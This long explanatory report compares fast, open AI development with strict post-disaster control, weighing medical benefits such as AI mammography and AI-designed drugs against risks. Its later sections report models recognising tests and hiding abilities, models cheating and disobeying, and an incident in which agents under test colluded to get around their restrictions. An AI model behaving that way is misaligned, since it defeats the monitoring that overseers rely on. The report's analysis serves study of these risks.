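# Fast, open AI development or strict control after an AI disaster: which is safer?

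## What are the two worlds, and what does "safer" mean?

Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how fast people should build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and who should get to see and use it. Much of the disagreement is about two possible futures. In the fast world, developers build AI quickly and openly, and its benefits, such as better medicine, are widely visible. In the strict world, a disaster caused by AI has led to secrecy, treaties and restricted research. Supporters of speed point to the patients whom new treatments would save, while supporters of restraint point to the chance that a powerful AI system escapes human control or helps someone kill on a large scale.

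The argument concerns general-purpose AI, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The most capable of these at any given time are called frontier models. The same report describes how AI is useful in healthcare, science and education, and sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider disruption of society, including the labour market.

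### The fast world and the strict world

In the fast world, private companies build most frontier models. They compete for customers, staff and investment, and they release a model as soon as they judge it ready. Researchers publish their methods. Some developers also publish their models' trained parameters, known as open weights, so that anyone can run or alter the models. The public experiences AI through products and services that keep improving, such as quicker diagnoses, new drugs and assistants at work. Governments fund AI, buy it and regulate some of its uses, but they do not decide which models a company may train.

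A closely similar published scenario is "Light-Touch", from *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier development. MIRI says this scenario would bring economic benefits quickly and do little to provoke other countries. It also expects companies to race and to release highly capable models openly, and it doubts that governments would stay uninvolved once AI mattered to their militaries and economies.

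The strict world begins with the disaster. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank CFG, describes one way something like it could come about. An American company releases the weights of a model that is good at finding obscure software flaws, with safeguards designed to survive tampering. In December 2027 a research collective breaks the safeguards. Uncensored copies spread, nobody can recall them, and ransomware cripples retailers, logistics networks and town governments. By mid-2028 the United States, the EU and China have rushed through matching laws against openly publishing models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU has also turned its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers.

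A fully strict world would go further. Governments would license frontier training and track how much computing power, or compute, each project uses. Developers would stop publishing their methods and move the most advanced work to guarded sites. A treaty would bind at least the United States and China, and it would need verification, or outside checks that each side is complying. The public would see approved products but little of the research behind them. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, includes an extreme option in which researchers and auditors work inside a secure data centre and may not leave or send information out.

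### Parts that come separately

Each world combines five separate factors: pace, openness, regulation, international agreement and the disaster itself. People have already proposed other combinations of them.

Development can be fast and secret. In MIRI's "US National Project" scenario, the American government races to build advanced AI and gain control over its development worldwide, using tight security to keep the technology from spreading. There is no treaty, and the project can start without a disaster.

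Development can also be slow and open. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project recommended this combination in *AI 2040*, a long scenario. Its central proposal, Plan A, has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the means as slower research, more transparency from the laboratories and a wider spread of power across companies and countries. Even under this plan, change would be fast. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, only 8% of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

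Under Plan A, developers publish nearly all their algorithms, code and documentation, but keep the weights of frontier models locked in data centres. *A short summary of AI 2040* says the weights are withheld because a covert project could use them to attempt its own rapid build-up, and because anyone who has them can remove a model's safeguards. Publishing algorithms carries a risk too. The AI Futures Project's very rough guess is that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full research transparency, about 47% if auditors filtered what left the data centres, and about 14% if nobody could leave. It still recommends full transparency because it fears badly informed regulation more than covert projects. Someone who fears covert projects more could accept all the same figures and prefer that nobody be allowed to leave.

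Rules are compatible with speed. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) argues for narrow rules against specific, measurable risks, and warns against measures that reduce competition or reserve advanced AI for a select few. Slowing frontier AI development also need not slow medicine. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that the search for treatments can continue without superintelligence.

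Strict rules and a disaster can also occur without each other. MIRI wants governments to build the means of halting AI now, before a disaster. And a disaster may not lead to any restraint. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests that a pandemic made with AI's help could become a reason to adopt AI faster, to prepare for the next one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which competitors keep racing after a limited disaster unless it changes what they stand to gain or lose.

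### Disasters, warning shots and catastrophes

An AI disaster is an event in which AI is a main cause of many deaths or of very large damage, short of ending civilisation. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the intergovernmental OECD, classes disasters as the most severe type of AI incident. An AI incident causes actual harm to people's health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. A serious incident involves a death or harm of similar weight. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. The paper classes near misses as hazards rather than incidents.

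A catastrophe is an outcome from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or permanent loss of control to AI. Usage varies, which causes confusion. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), for example, applies "AI catastrophe" to events on the scale of a major natural disaster, which might kill only dozens of people. Survivors of such an event can investigate it and change the law, but nobody could do so after a catastrophe as defined here.

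*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the international safety report's definition of loss of control, which covers AI systems that operate outside anyone's control where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Loss of control may therefore be a disaster if regaining control is costly, and is a catastrophe if regaining it is impossible.

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event that people read as evidence of worse to come. It doesn't have to kill anyone. *The AI Safety community* counts alarming test results, the release of a strong AI agent and widespread automation of office work as possible warning shots, along with accidents and misuse. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) lists two loss-of-control incidents from July 2026 that fit this broad definition, one involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face and one at the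 UK AI Security Institute. But a disaster can fail as a warning shot. If AI helps hackers cut off a city's water and the public blames only the hackers, people will have learned little about AI.

Misuse and misalignment are the two kinds of cause that recur throughout the debate. Misuse means a person does harm with AI, and MIRI includes careless users as well as malicious ones. Misalignment means an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists a third common category, structural risks, and argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. The distinction between misuse and misalignment affects what rules can do, because locked weights and checks on users make misuse harder but offer little protection against a misaligned system inside the laboratory that built it.

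A race is a competition in which each developer or state gains by being first and loses by taking more care than its rivals. A company with no rivals might hurry for its own reasons, but it would not be racing. Rivalry does harm by reducing caution. According to MIRI, racing leaves developers less able to do safety research or notice signs of danger.

### Three meanings of "safer"

The simplest meaning of "safer" is fewer deaths in the next decade, and it is also the easiest meaning to collect evidence for. The count includes both the victims of an AI disaster and patients who die waiting for a treatment that faster research would have found. The strict world starts with a heavy loss on this measure because its disaster has already happened.

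"Safer" can also mean a lower total probability of catastrophe, from all causes and over a long period. The Forecasting Research Institute used one version of this measure when it asked experts and practised forecasters how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. It defined this as the world's population falling below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause. There are no past cases from which to calculate this probability, so estimates rest on judgement. One world could have fewer deaths than the other for ten years and still have a higher probability of catastrophe.

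The last meaning of "safer" is being better able to correct mistakes, whether by stopping a training run, withdrawing a dangerous model or repealing a bad rule. Open weights make this harder, because nobody can withdraw a file that thousands of people have copied. To keep AI progress reversible, Plan A has China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia. Each country's data centres are within easy military reach of its rival, so both sides would lose their machines if the treaty collapsed.

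Strict control can also be hard to reverse. A government that alone controls the best AI may be impossible to vote out or contradict. Bengio and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem, an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

MIRI's ratings of its four scenarios show how much the answer depends on which danger one has in mind. In one of them, "Threat of Sabotage," states hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to wreck them.

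| MIRI's scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are judgements, not measurements, by an organisation that campaigns for the halt. The table also has no column for deaths from delayed medicine, though a reader who cares most about the next decade would want one. MIRI lists delayed benefits among the drawbacks of a halt but does not rate them as a danger.

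### What a disaster reveals

Which world is safer is a different question from which policy is safer, because the strict world has had a disaster. That disaster is evidence that AI is dangerous, even if the new rules then reduce the danger.

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on using betting markets to make decisions, explains the general point with vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin lowers the risk of death a little at most. Much of the difference seems to arise because people with high levels also tend to be richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. P(A|B) is the probability of A when one observes B, and P(A|do(B)) is the probability of A when someone brings B about. Someone choosing between policies needs the second probability. *Prediction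 Markets are Confounded* gives a political example in which the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States is 2/7 whichever candidate one puts into office, but differs between the candidates when one only observes who won.

An invented example shows how much this matters for AI. None of its numbers is an estimate. Suppose that AI is hard to control with probability 20% and easy to control with probability 80%. A disaster occurs with probability 50% if AI is hard to control and 5% if it is easy. The overall chance of a disaster is then

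0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.14.

Of that 14%, 10 percentage points come from the hard case. After a disaster, the probability that AI is hard to control rises to 0.10 / 0.14, or about 71%. If no disaster occurs, it falls to 0.10 / 0.86, or about 12%.

Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 40% if AI is hard to control and there are no strict rules, 20% if it is hard to control and strict rules are in force, and 1% if it is easy to control, with or without the rules. The risk in the strict world is then 0.71 × 20% + 0.29 × 1%, or about 15%. The risk in the fast world is 0.12 × 40% + 0.88 × 1%, or about 5.5%.

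| Invented example | AI is hard to control | Catastrophe, no strict rules | Catastrophe, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a disaster | 71% | 29% | 15% (strict world) |
| Without a disaster | 12% | 5.5% (fast world) | 3.2% |

The strict world is nearly three times as dangerous as the fast one, even though its rules have cut its risk from about 29% to about 15%. Someone who compared only the two worlds would blame the rules for a danger that the disaster had revealed. The strict world would be safer than the fast one only if its rules cut the risk in the hard case from 40% to about 7%.

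Comparing policies before anyone knows whether a disaster will come gives a different ranking. The total probability of catastrophe is 8.8% with no strict rules, 6.8% with strict rules only after a disaster, and 4.8% with strict rules from the start. The example favors the rules because it leaves out the harms they could cause, such as deaths from delayed drugs and governments abusing their powers.

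The comparison also depends on the kind of disaster. If a disaster were equally likely whether AI was hard or easy to control, as might be true of some terrorist attacks, it would not be evidence either way. The probability of "hard" would stay at 20% in both worlds, and the strict world would be safer, at 4.8% against 8.8%. A period without disasters can also mislead, by giving false reassurance. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The better AI systems are at hiding such abilities, the weaker the absence of a disaster is as evidence of safety.

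Actual forecasts show the same complication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, experts judged extinction more than twice as likely if a certain warning shot occurred by 2030, with AI systems depriving large numbers of people of their assets, votes, movement or other basic freedoms, than if it did not. A commenter found this surprising, since such a shock might also frighten governments into action. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that they might not have expected this kind of event to provoke a useful response. It pointed to its other study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which asked about warning shots that killed many people or did great damage. In that study, the participants most worried about AI would lower their estimate of the risk after such events, mostly because they expected society to react.

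## What good would fast development do?

Medicine is the usual example of what people would gain from fast AI development. It is also a good field for checking such claims, because doctors test new methods on patients and publish the results. Those results already show some benefits from AI. Larger benefits, such as cures for most cancers, are still predictions, many of them about AI systems that nobody has built.

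### What trials and tests have shown

The best evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could take over part of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. It also marked suspicious areas.

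The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise this rate by more than 20%. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, which is within the 20% limit, but the trial did not establish that AI lowers the rate. With about 53,000 women in each group, there were roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it.

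Other results were clearer. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Earlier results from the same trial, summarized in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, showed a 44% fall in radiologists' reading work. The gain in detection was in invasive cancers, not in those still confined to where they began, which lessens the worry that screening is finding small growths that would never have harmed patients. Nobody yet knows whether fewer women will die. The most certain benefit is saving the time of radiologists, who are scarce.

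Microsoft's diagnosis study, published in *Science* in October 2026, has more striking numbers but used simulated cases. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. In the set-up described in Microsoft's 2025 paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a doctor or an AI system starts with a short summary of a case and must request each further detail from a second AI model that holds the full record. The score counts the accuracy of the final diagnosis and the cost of the visits and tests.

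According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while general physicians correctly diagnosed 36.1%. In 325 cases based on emergency department records, it scored 80.3% and the physicians scored 46.8%. The tests it chose would also have cost a third to a half as much as theirs. The physicians could consult reference works, but each worked alone. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that specialists or whole teams usually handle cases as hard as the journal's, and the study included neither.

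Evidence from real patients is more modest. Google and a Boston hospital had 98 people describe their symptoms to AMIE, an experimental medical chatbot, before a primary care appointment, while a doctor watched every conversation. Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026) reports that the final diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of cases and among its first seven in 90%. The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety, though they stepped in during five conversations to clarify a clinical point. Physicians' treatment plans were more practical and better value than AMIE's. The study did not measure whether patients ended up healthier.

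### The most advanced AI-designed drugs

Whether regulators have approved an AI-designed drug depends on what counts as AI-designed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not classify drugs by whether a company used AI to find them (IntuitionLabs, 2026). One candidate is lirafugratinib, which the FDA approved in September 2026 for bile duct cancer with particular genetic changes. Heffernan, in the investor's column *AI is finding drugs faster*, reports that Relay Therapeutics discovered it on a platform that combines computation with laboratory experiments. In the trial behind the approval, which had no comparison group, 46% of 116 patients responded to the drug. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), which its editors last checked in November, lists no AI-discovered drug as approved.

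The next in line is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis from the Japanese company Takeda. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that in two large trials, 61.3% and 51.9% of patients on zasocitinib had improved by at least 90% on a standard scale after 16 weeks, against 5% and 4% on placebo and about 16% on apremilast, an older pill. In June 2026, zasocitinib also beat a newer rival, Sotyktu, in a direct comparison, according to Gardner's *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (2026). The FDA should decide whether to approve zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

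Zasocitinib is a good drug but doubtful evidence for the benefits of AI. Nimbus, which discovered it, used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a protein that researchers already knew was a target. Nimbus's head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Psoriasis patients also have a close alternative in Johnson & Johnson's pill Icotyde, which the FDA has already approved. In Icotyde's own trials, as many as 55% of patients had the same 90% improvement. Comparisons between separate trials are unreliable, but a patient who can get Icotyde may gain little from zasocitinib.

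Rentosertib has a better claim to being an AI-designed drug, because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose its target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. However, the trial was mainly a test of safety, and it was too small and short to settle whether the drug works. A trial of about 320 patients began in China in September 2026, with main results due in October 2029. Another late-stage candidate is GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that Generate Biomedicines optimized with AI so that patients would need an injection only every six months. Results from its two large trials are expected in late 2028 or early 2029.

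### From idea to treated patient

A new drug starts with a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. Chemists then look for a molecule that acts on it. If laboratory and animal tests go well, the drug enters human trials in three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dose, phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people. A regulator then decides whether to approve it. If it is approved, somebody still has to manufacture it and pay for it, and a doctor has to prescribe it.

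| Step | What AI has changed so far |
|---|---|
| Target | Sometimes finds new ones, though most AI projects start from known targets |
| Molecule | Cuts years from the search, by companies' own figures |
| Trials | More drugs pass phase 1; no clear gain in phase 2 or in overall time |
| Approval | Regulators use and accept a few AI tools; no measured saving in time |
| Manufacture | Little evidence of any effect on patients yet |
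| Access | Screening and diagnosis could reach more people; drug prices need not fall |

The time savings are in the early steps. Heffernan reports that Insilico took 12 to 18 months on average to reach a candidate for testing, against the 2.5 to 4 years it attributes to traditional methods. AI accounts for a little under half of the saving, based on figures from Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov. In City News Service's *AI-Driven Drug Research Hastens Discovery, But Can It Lead to Clinical Success?* (2026), he puts the usual time at about four and a half years, credits research in China with saving roughly two years, and says that adding AI brings the total down to as little as nine to 12 months.

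Roland (2026) writes in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that total drug development time across the industry in 2025 matched its longest of the past decade. Trials ran longer, partly because of enrolment, and companies left longer gaps between them. AI has not obviously fixed this. In a randomised test on 355 patient charts, which Heffernan describes, staff with an AI language model judged eligibility for a cancer trial more accurately (76.5% against 71.1%) but were barely faster (37.4 minutes per chart against 37.8).

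AI could help more by reducing failures, since most drugs that enter trials never reach patients. Counts of trial successes differ. The last column below is the product of the two success rates, which is roughly the chance of passing both phases.

| Group of drugs | Pass phase 1 | Pass phase 2 | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industry | 52% | 29% | 15% |
| 129 AI-enabled drugs in trials by March 2026 | 77.8% | 19.5% | 15% |
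| Boston Consulting Group's 2024 count of AI drugs | 80–90% | about 40% | 32–36% |

In the larger and newer count, which Heffernan takes from the journal *Cancer Treatment Reviews*, AI-enabled drugs fail later but do no better overall. The comparison may be unfair to them, because more than half of the 129 were cancer drugs. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that cancer drugs have less than a 5% chance of getting through all three phases, which take 10.8 years on average. Roland made a fairer comparison, between small companies that use AI and similar ones that don't. The AI group's phase 1 success rate was 75%, well above its peers', and its phase 2 rate was about the same. If that holds up, AI does raise the number of drugs that survive both phases. But the sample was small, and success rates for the industry as a whole had not changed.

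*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a possible explanation for the difference between the phases. Success in phase 1 depends largely on the molecule, and AI is good at designing molecules that are safe and that the body handles well. Success in phase 2 depends on whether acting on the target helps the patient, and researchers often don't understand the disease well enough to predict this. Choosing a familiar target also makes phase 1 easier to pass, so some of AI's apparent success there may be due to companies' cautious choices.

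Even if AI makes drugs cheaper to develop, patients may not see lower prices. 2 Minute Medicine's *AI-designed drugs hit 90% Phase I success rate in trials* (2026) notes that safer candidates could reduce the cost of specialty drugs only if companies pass the savings on. Patients do not benefit from a cure their health service cannot afford, however quickly AI found it.

### Amodei's case for much faster progress

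Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects much more from AI than its record so far would suggest. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that another year or two of steady improvement would probably produce AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks regulators would then receive many more drug candidates, with larger effects and fewer side effects. Some would treat diseases that no drug has successfully treated before, and others would belong to entirely new classes of therapy, as antibodies once did. Larger effects would also shorten the trials that now take up most of the development time, because researchers need fewer people to detect a large effect than a small one.

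Amodei worries most that drug regulators could not keep up. He estimates that drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory system, partly because the rules are designed for candidates that mostly fail or prove unsafe. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI-based methods, so that they can adopt each method as soon as it works. A model might predict a drug's toxicity and spare researchers some animal tests, or help them choose a dose. It might also supply a synthetic control arm, a computed comparison group that replaces some of the patients who would otherwise receive a placebo. He also suggests developing more surrogate endpoints, early signs that stand in for a slow outcome such as the progress of dementia.

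He does not want the same leniency for AI itself. The essay also proposes compulsory outside testing of frontier models and a government power to block their release. Anthropic would profit from wider use of AI in medicine, but the proposal for drug regulators doesn't depend on trusting the company's forecasts, because if the new methods never work, regulators will have lost little by writing standards for them. Regulators have already started. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) describes draft FDA guidance from January 2025 on judging the credibility of AI evidence, and the FDA's first approval of an AI tool for use in drug trials, in December 2025. That tool helps pathologists score liver biopsies.

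The objection is that trials and access limit how quickly new drugs help patients, and that extra intelligence does little to speed up either. Rentosertib's current trial treats each patient for a year, no matter how much computing power is available. AI also can't yet reliably predict what a drug will do in people. The software company Schrödinger, which helped invent zasocitinib, stopped another of its drugs in 2025 after it appeared to have contributed to two deaths in a phase 1 trial. Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped a candidate because patients' long-term results looked no different from the natural course of their disease. A synthetic control arm would have to predict that natural course very accurately to catch such a failure. Regulators also insist on trials partly because of past harm, including the thalidomide disaster.

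At the midpoints of Insilico's figures, AI shortens the search for a molecule from about 3.25 years to 1.25. Trials and approval take another seven and a half years, so the total falls from roughly 10.75 years to 8.75, or by a little under a fifth. Zasocitinib fits this pattern, since Nimbus identified the compound in 2020 and the FDA will decide on it in 2027. Lirafugratinib gives Amodei some support, because a high response rate in 116 patients was enough for approval. The objection looks stronger for the next several years, but it is weaker against AI that understands disease far better than today's researchers do, since such AI could send fewer useless drugs into trials.

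### Would specialised AI be enough?

If most of the medical benefit comes from specialised tools, people could have it without building ever more capable general models. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It*, take roughly this view and expect narrowly focused AI to help. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* describes how an ambitious version might work. A weak AI would translate the medical facts in published papers into a special-purpose language. Researchers would then train a new AI on those facts alone, leaving out programming, human psychology and any hint of a wider world, and would stop at the first warning sign. MIRI thinks this might produce cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing before any such sign appeared.

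MIRI's claim is much more guarded than that summary suggests. MIRI does not expect the project to work in practice, would trust only a handful of people to run it, and would rather nobody tried. Part of the reason is that general reasoning helps with medicine, so an AI that keeps getting better at medicine will eventually get better at other things too. A specialised AI could be safe for a while and then become dangerous, with no obvious line between the two.

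The results so far partly support MIRI, because none of them needed a frontier model. The Swedish trial used an AI built for mammograms, and most of the screening took place before ChatGPT existed. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* describes the system behind rentosertib as a generative chemistry model that Insilico combined with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Zasocitinib came from simulation and machine learning aimed at a single protein.

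However, that record is biased towards older methods. Any drug that has reached phase 3 began in a laboratory years ago, when general models could contribute very little. Drugs found with today's general models would not reach late trials until the 2030s, whether or not those models are better at finding drugs.

The evidence on diagnosis suggests the opposite. UA.News and Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* report separate results for general models on the difficult cases, with and without Microsoft's medical system.

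| General model | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% |

GPT-5 with a short, simple instruction did nearly as well as the full system, so most of the ability came from the general model. The medical layer helped weaker models more, and it cut the estimated cost per case with GPT-5 by about $3,000, from $8,400. Google's results were similarly mixed. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*, doctors preferred the medical system's answers to those of GPT-5.4 by 63 to 30, but the two scored 73.3% and 72.7% on multiple-choice questions about medicines.

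People also use "specialised" in two senses. Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group, is building a healthcare model with Microsoft that it contrasts with general-purpose AI, so the model is specialised in its purpose. MIRI means an AI with specialised knowledge that excludes people and computers. A system like AMIE could not meet that standard, because it has to talk with worried patients. An AI that met it might design a drug, but it could not replace doctors where they are scarce.

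Better diagnosis may not require models more capable than the existing GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, though. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without Microsoft's system, and Microsoft says that gains shrink as scores approach the maximum. On the difficult cases, GPT-5.5 alone did worse than the older GPT-5. The strongest medical reason to build more capable general models is the phase 2 problem. A model that could combine evidence from genetics, chemistry and patient records might choose much better drug targets. But the missing knowledge may have to come from experiments that nobody has done, and even a more capable model would depend on their results. No trial has settled this yet.

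### What strict control would cost medicine

How much good the strict world would lose depends on what its governments restrict. They might only stop developers from training models more capable than today's, or they might also limit who can use existing models and what researchers can publish. The estimates below are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Benefit | If only new frontier training stops | If access and publication are restricted too |
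|---|---|---|
| AI reading of mammograms | Left alone | Mostly left alone |
| AI-designed drugs already in trials | Left alone | Left alone |
| Diagnosis with existing general models | Mostly left alone | Slowed, or stopped where governments withdraw the models |
| New drugs from specialised tools | Mostly left alone | Slowed |
| Cures that need far more capable AI | Stopped while the ban lasts | Stopped while the ban lasts |

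This order could change depending on the kind of disaster. If someone used AI to make a pathogen, governments might restrict biological design tools first and leave doctors' chatbots unrestricted. That would set back drug discovery more than diagnosis, even though drug discovery uses the specialised tools that MIRI considers less dangerous.

If a new drug takes seven or eight years to get through trials and approval, a ban on frontier training in 2027 would change few of the drugs that reach patients before about 2034, because most of those are already in trials or close to them. Losses in screening and diagnosis could come sooner, because a hospital can start using new software without waiting for a new drug. A government could also halt frontier training and still speed up drug approval by adopting Amodei's reforms, which would help any drug that met the new standards, including those found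 without AI.

Delayed medical progress is the largest possible loss from a long ban, but also the least certain. If Amodei is right that AI could greatly speed up this progress, a ban would postpone treatments for diseases that now kill millions of people a year, and the death toll would grow with each year of delay. If the limits are biology, trials and money, much of the progress would have been slow even with fast AI development.

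## How does danger build up when development is fast?

The same general ability that might help an AI system choose a better drug target can also help it find a flaw in a hospital's software. As that ability grows, danger can build up in four ways. Developers can become unable to test and oversee their models. AI can speed up the research that produces the next AI. Dangerous skills can spread to more people, and society can come to depend on systems it cannot easily withdraw.

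### Capability ahead of testing

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it on tasks that a dangerous system could complete, such as breaking into a guarded network. If the model fails, the developer can argue that it could not do much harm, whatever its aims. If it succeeds, the developer must show either that the model would not misuse the ability or that safeguards would stop it. Both are much harder to establish, and the developer is already training the next model in the meantime.

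According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's models now score so high on its best task-based tests of automated AI research that the tests can't separate a capable model from a more capable one. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, that abilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

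METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment part of that report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because safeguards or alignment training would prevent harm. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. It still matters for the fast world, since a model that is safe mainly because it is weak gives little assurance about a stronger successor.

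The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, whose author works at OpenAI and Harvard, takes a calmer view. It argues that today's models cheat, cut corners and disobey, but that their failures usually relate to the task at hand, and that they do not pretend to do one job while secretly pursuing another. If so, a company can set one model to watch another without expecting them to collude, and more monitoring will catch more failures. The Hugging Face incident in July, in which agents being tested at OpenAI worked together to get around their restrictions, casts doubt on the expectation that models will not collude. The author also accepts that scheming could emerge in more capable models.

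### AI speeding up AI research

AI companies now use AI for much of the work of building their next models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% of it by May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work by itself, with only broad human supervision, and by August it did 26%.

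This can become a loop. Better models complete more research tasks, and do so faster, which is like having a larger research staff. That extra labor helps produce still better models. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches top researchers at about today's running costs, a single developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

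Research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so the loop could fade instead of speeding up. The balance depends on a quantity called r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research put into it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and the workforce grows in line with the software's efficiency. In the simplest model, a tenfold improvement in the software then multiplies the pace of further progress by

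10^(1 − 1/r).

If r is 0.8, the pace falls to 56% of what it was, and if r is 1, it stays the same. The pace rises to about 1.5 times what it was if r is 1.2, and to about three times if r is 1.9. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

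Other limits could keep the loop from accelerating. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and if those experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, better software alone may not be enough. Training data could run short. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more however skilled its designers are. Chan and colleagues find the evidence on these limits mixed or indirect, and judge that AI does not yet help enough for the loop to take off.

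METR has made the most direct measurement of how far it has gone. Its staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares the company's recent progress with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) report these figures:

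| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The benchmark estimate under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The benchmark estimate with all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Individual staff members' guesses about their own work | Up to 12 times |

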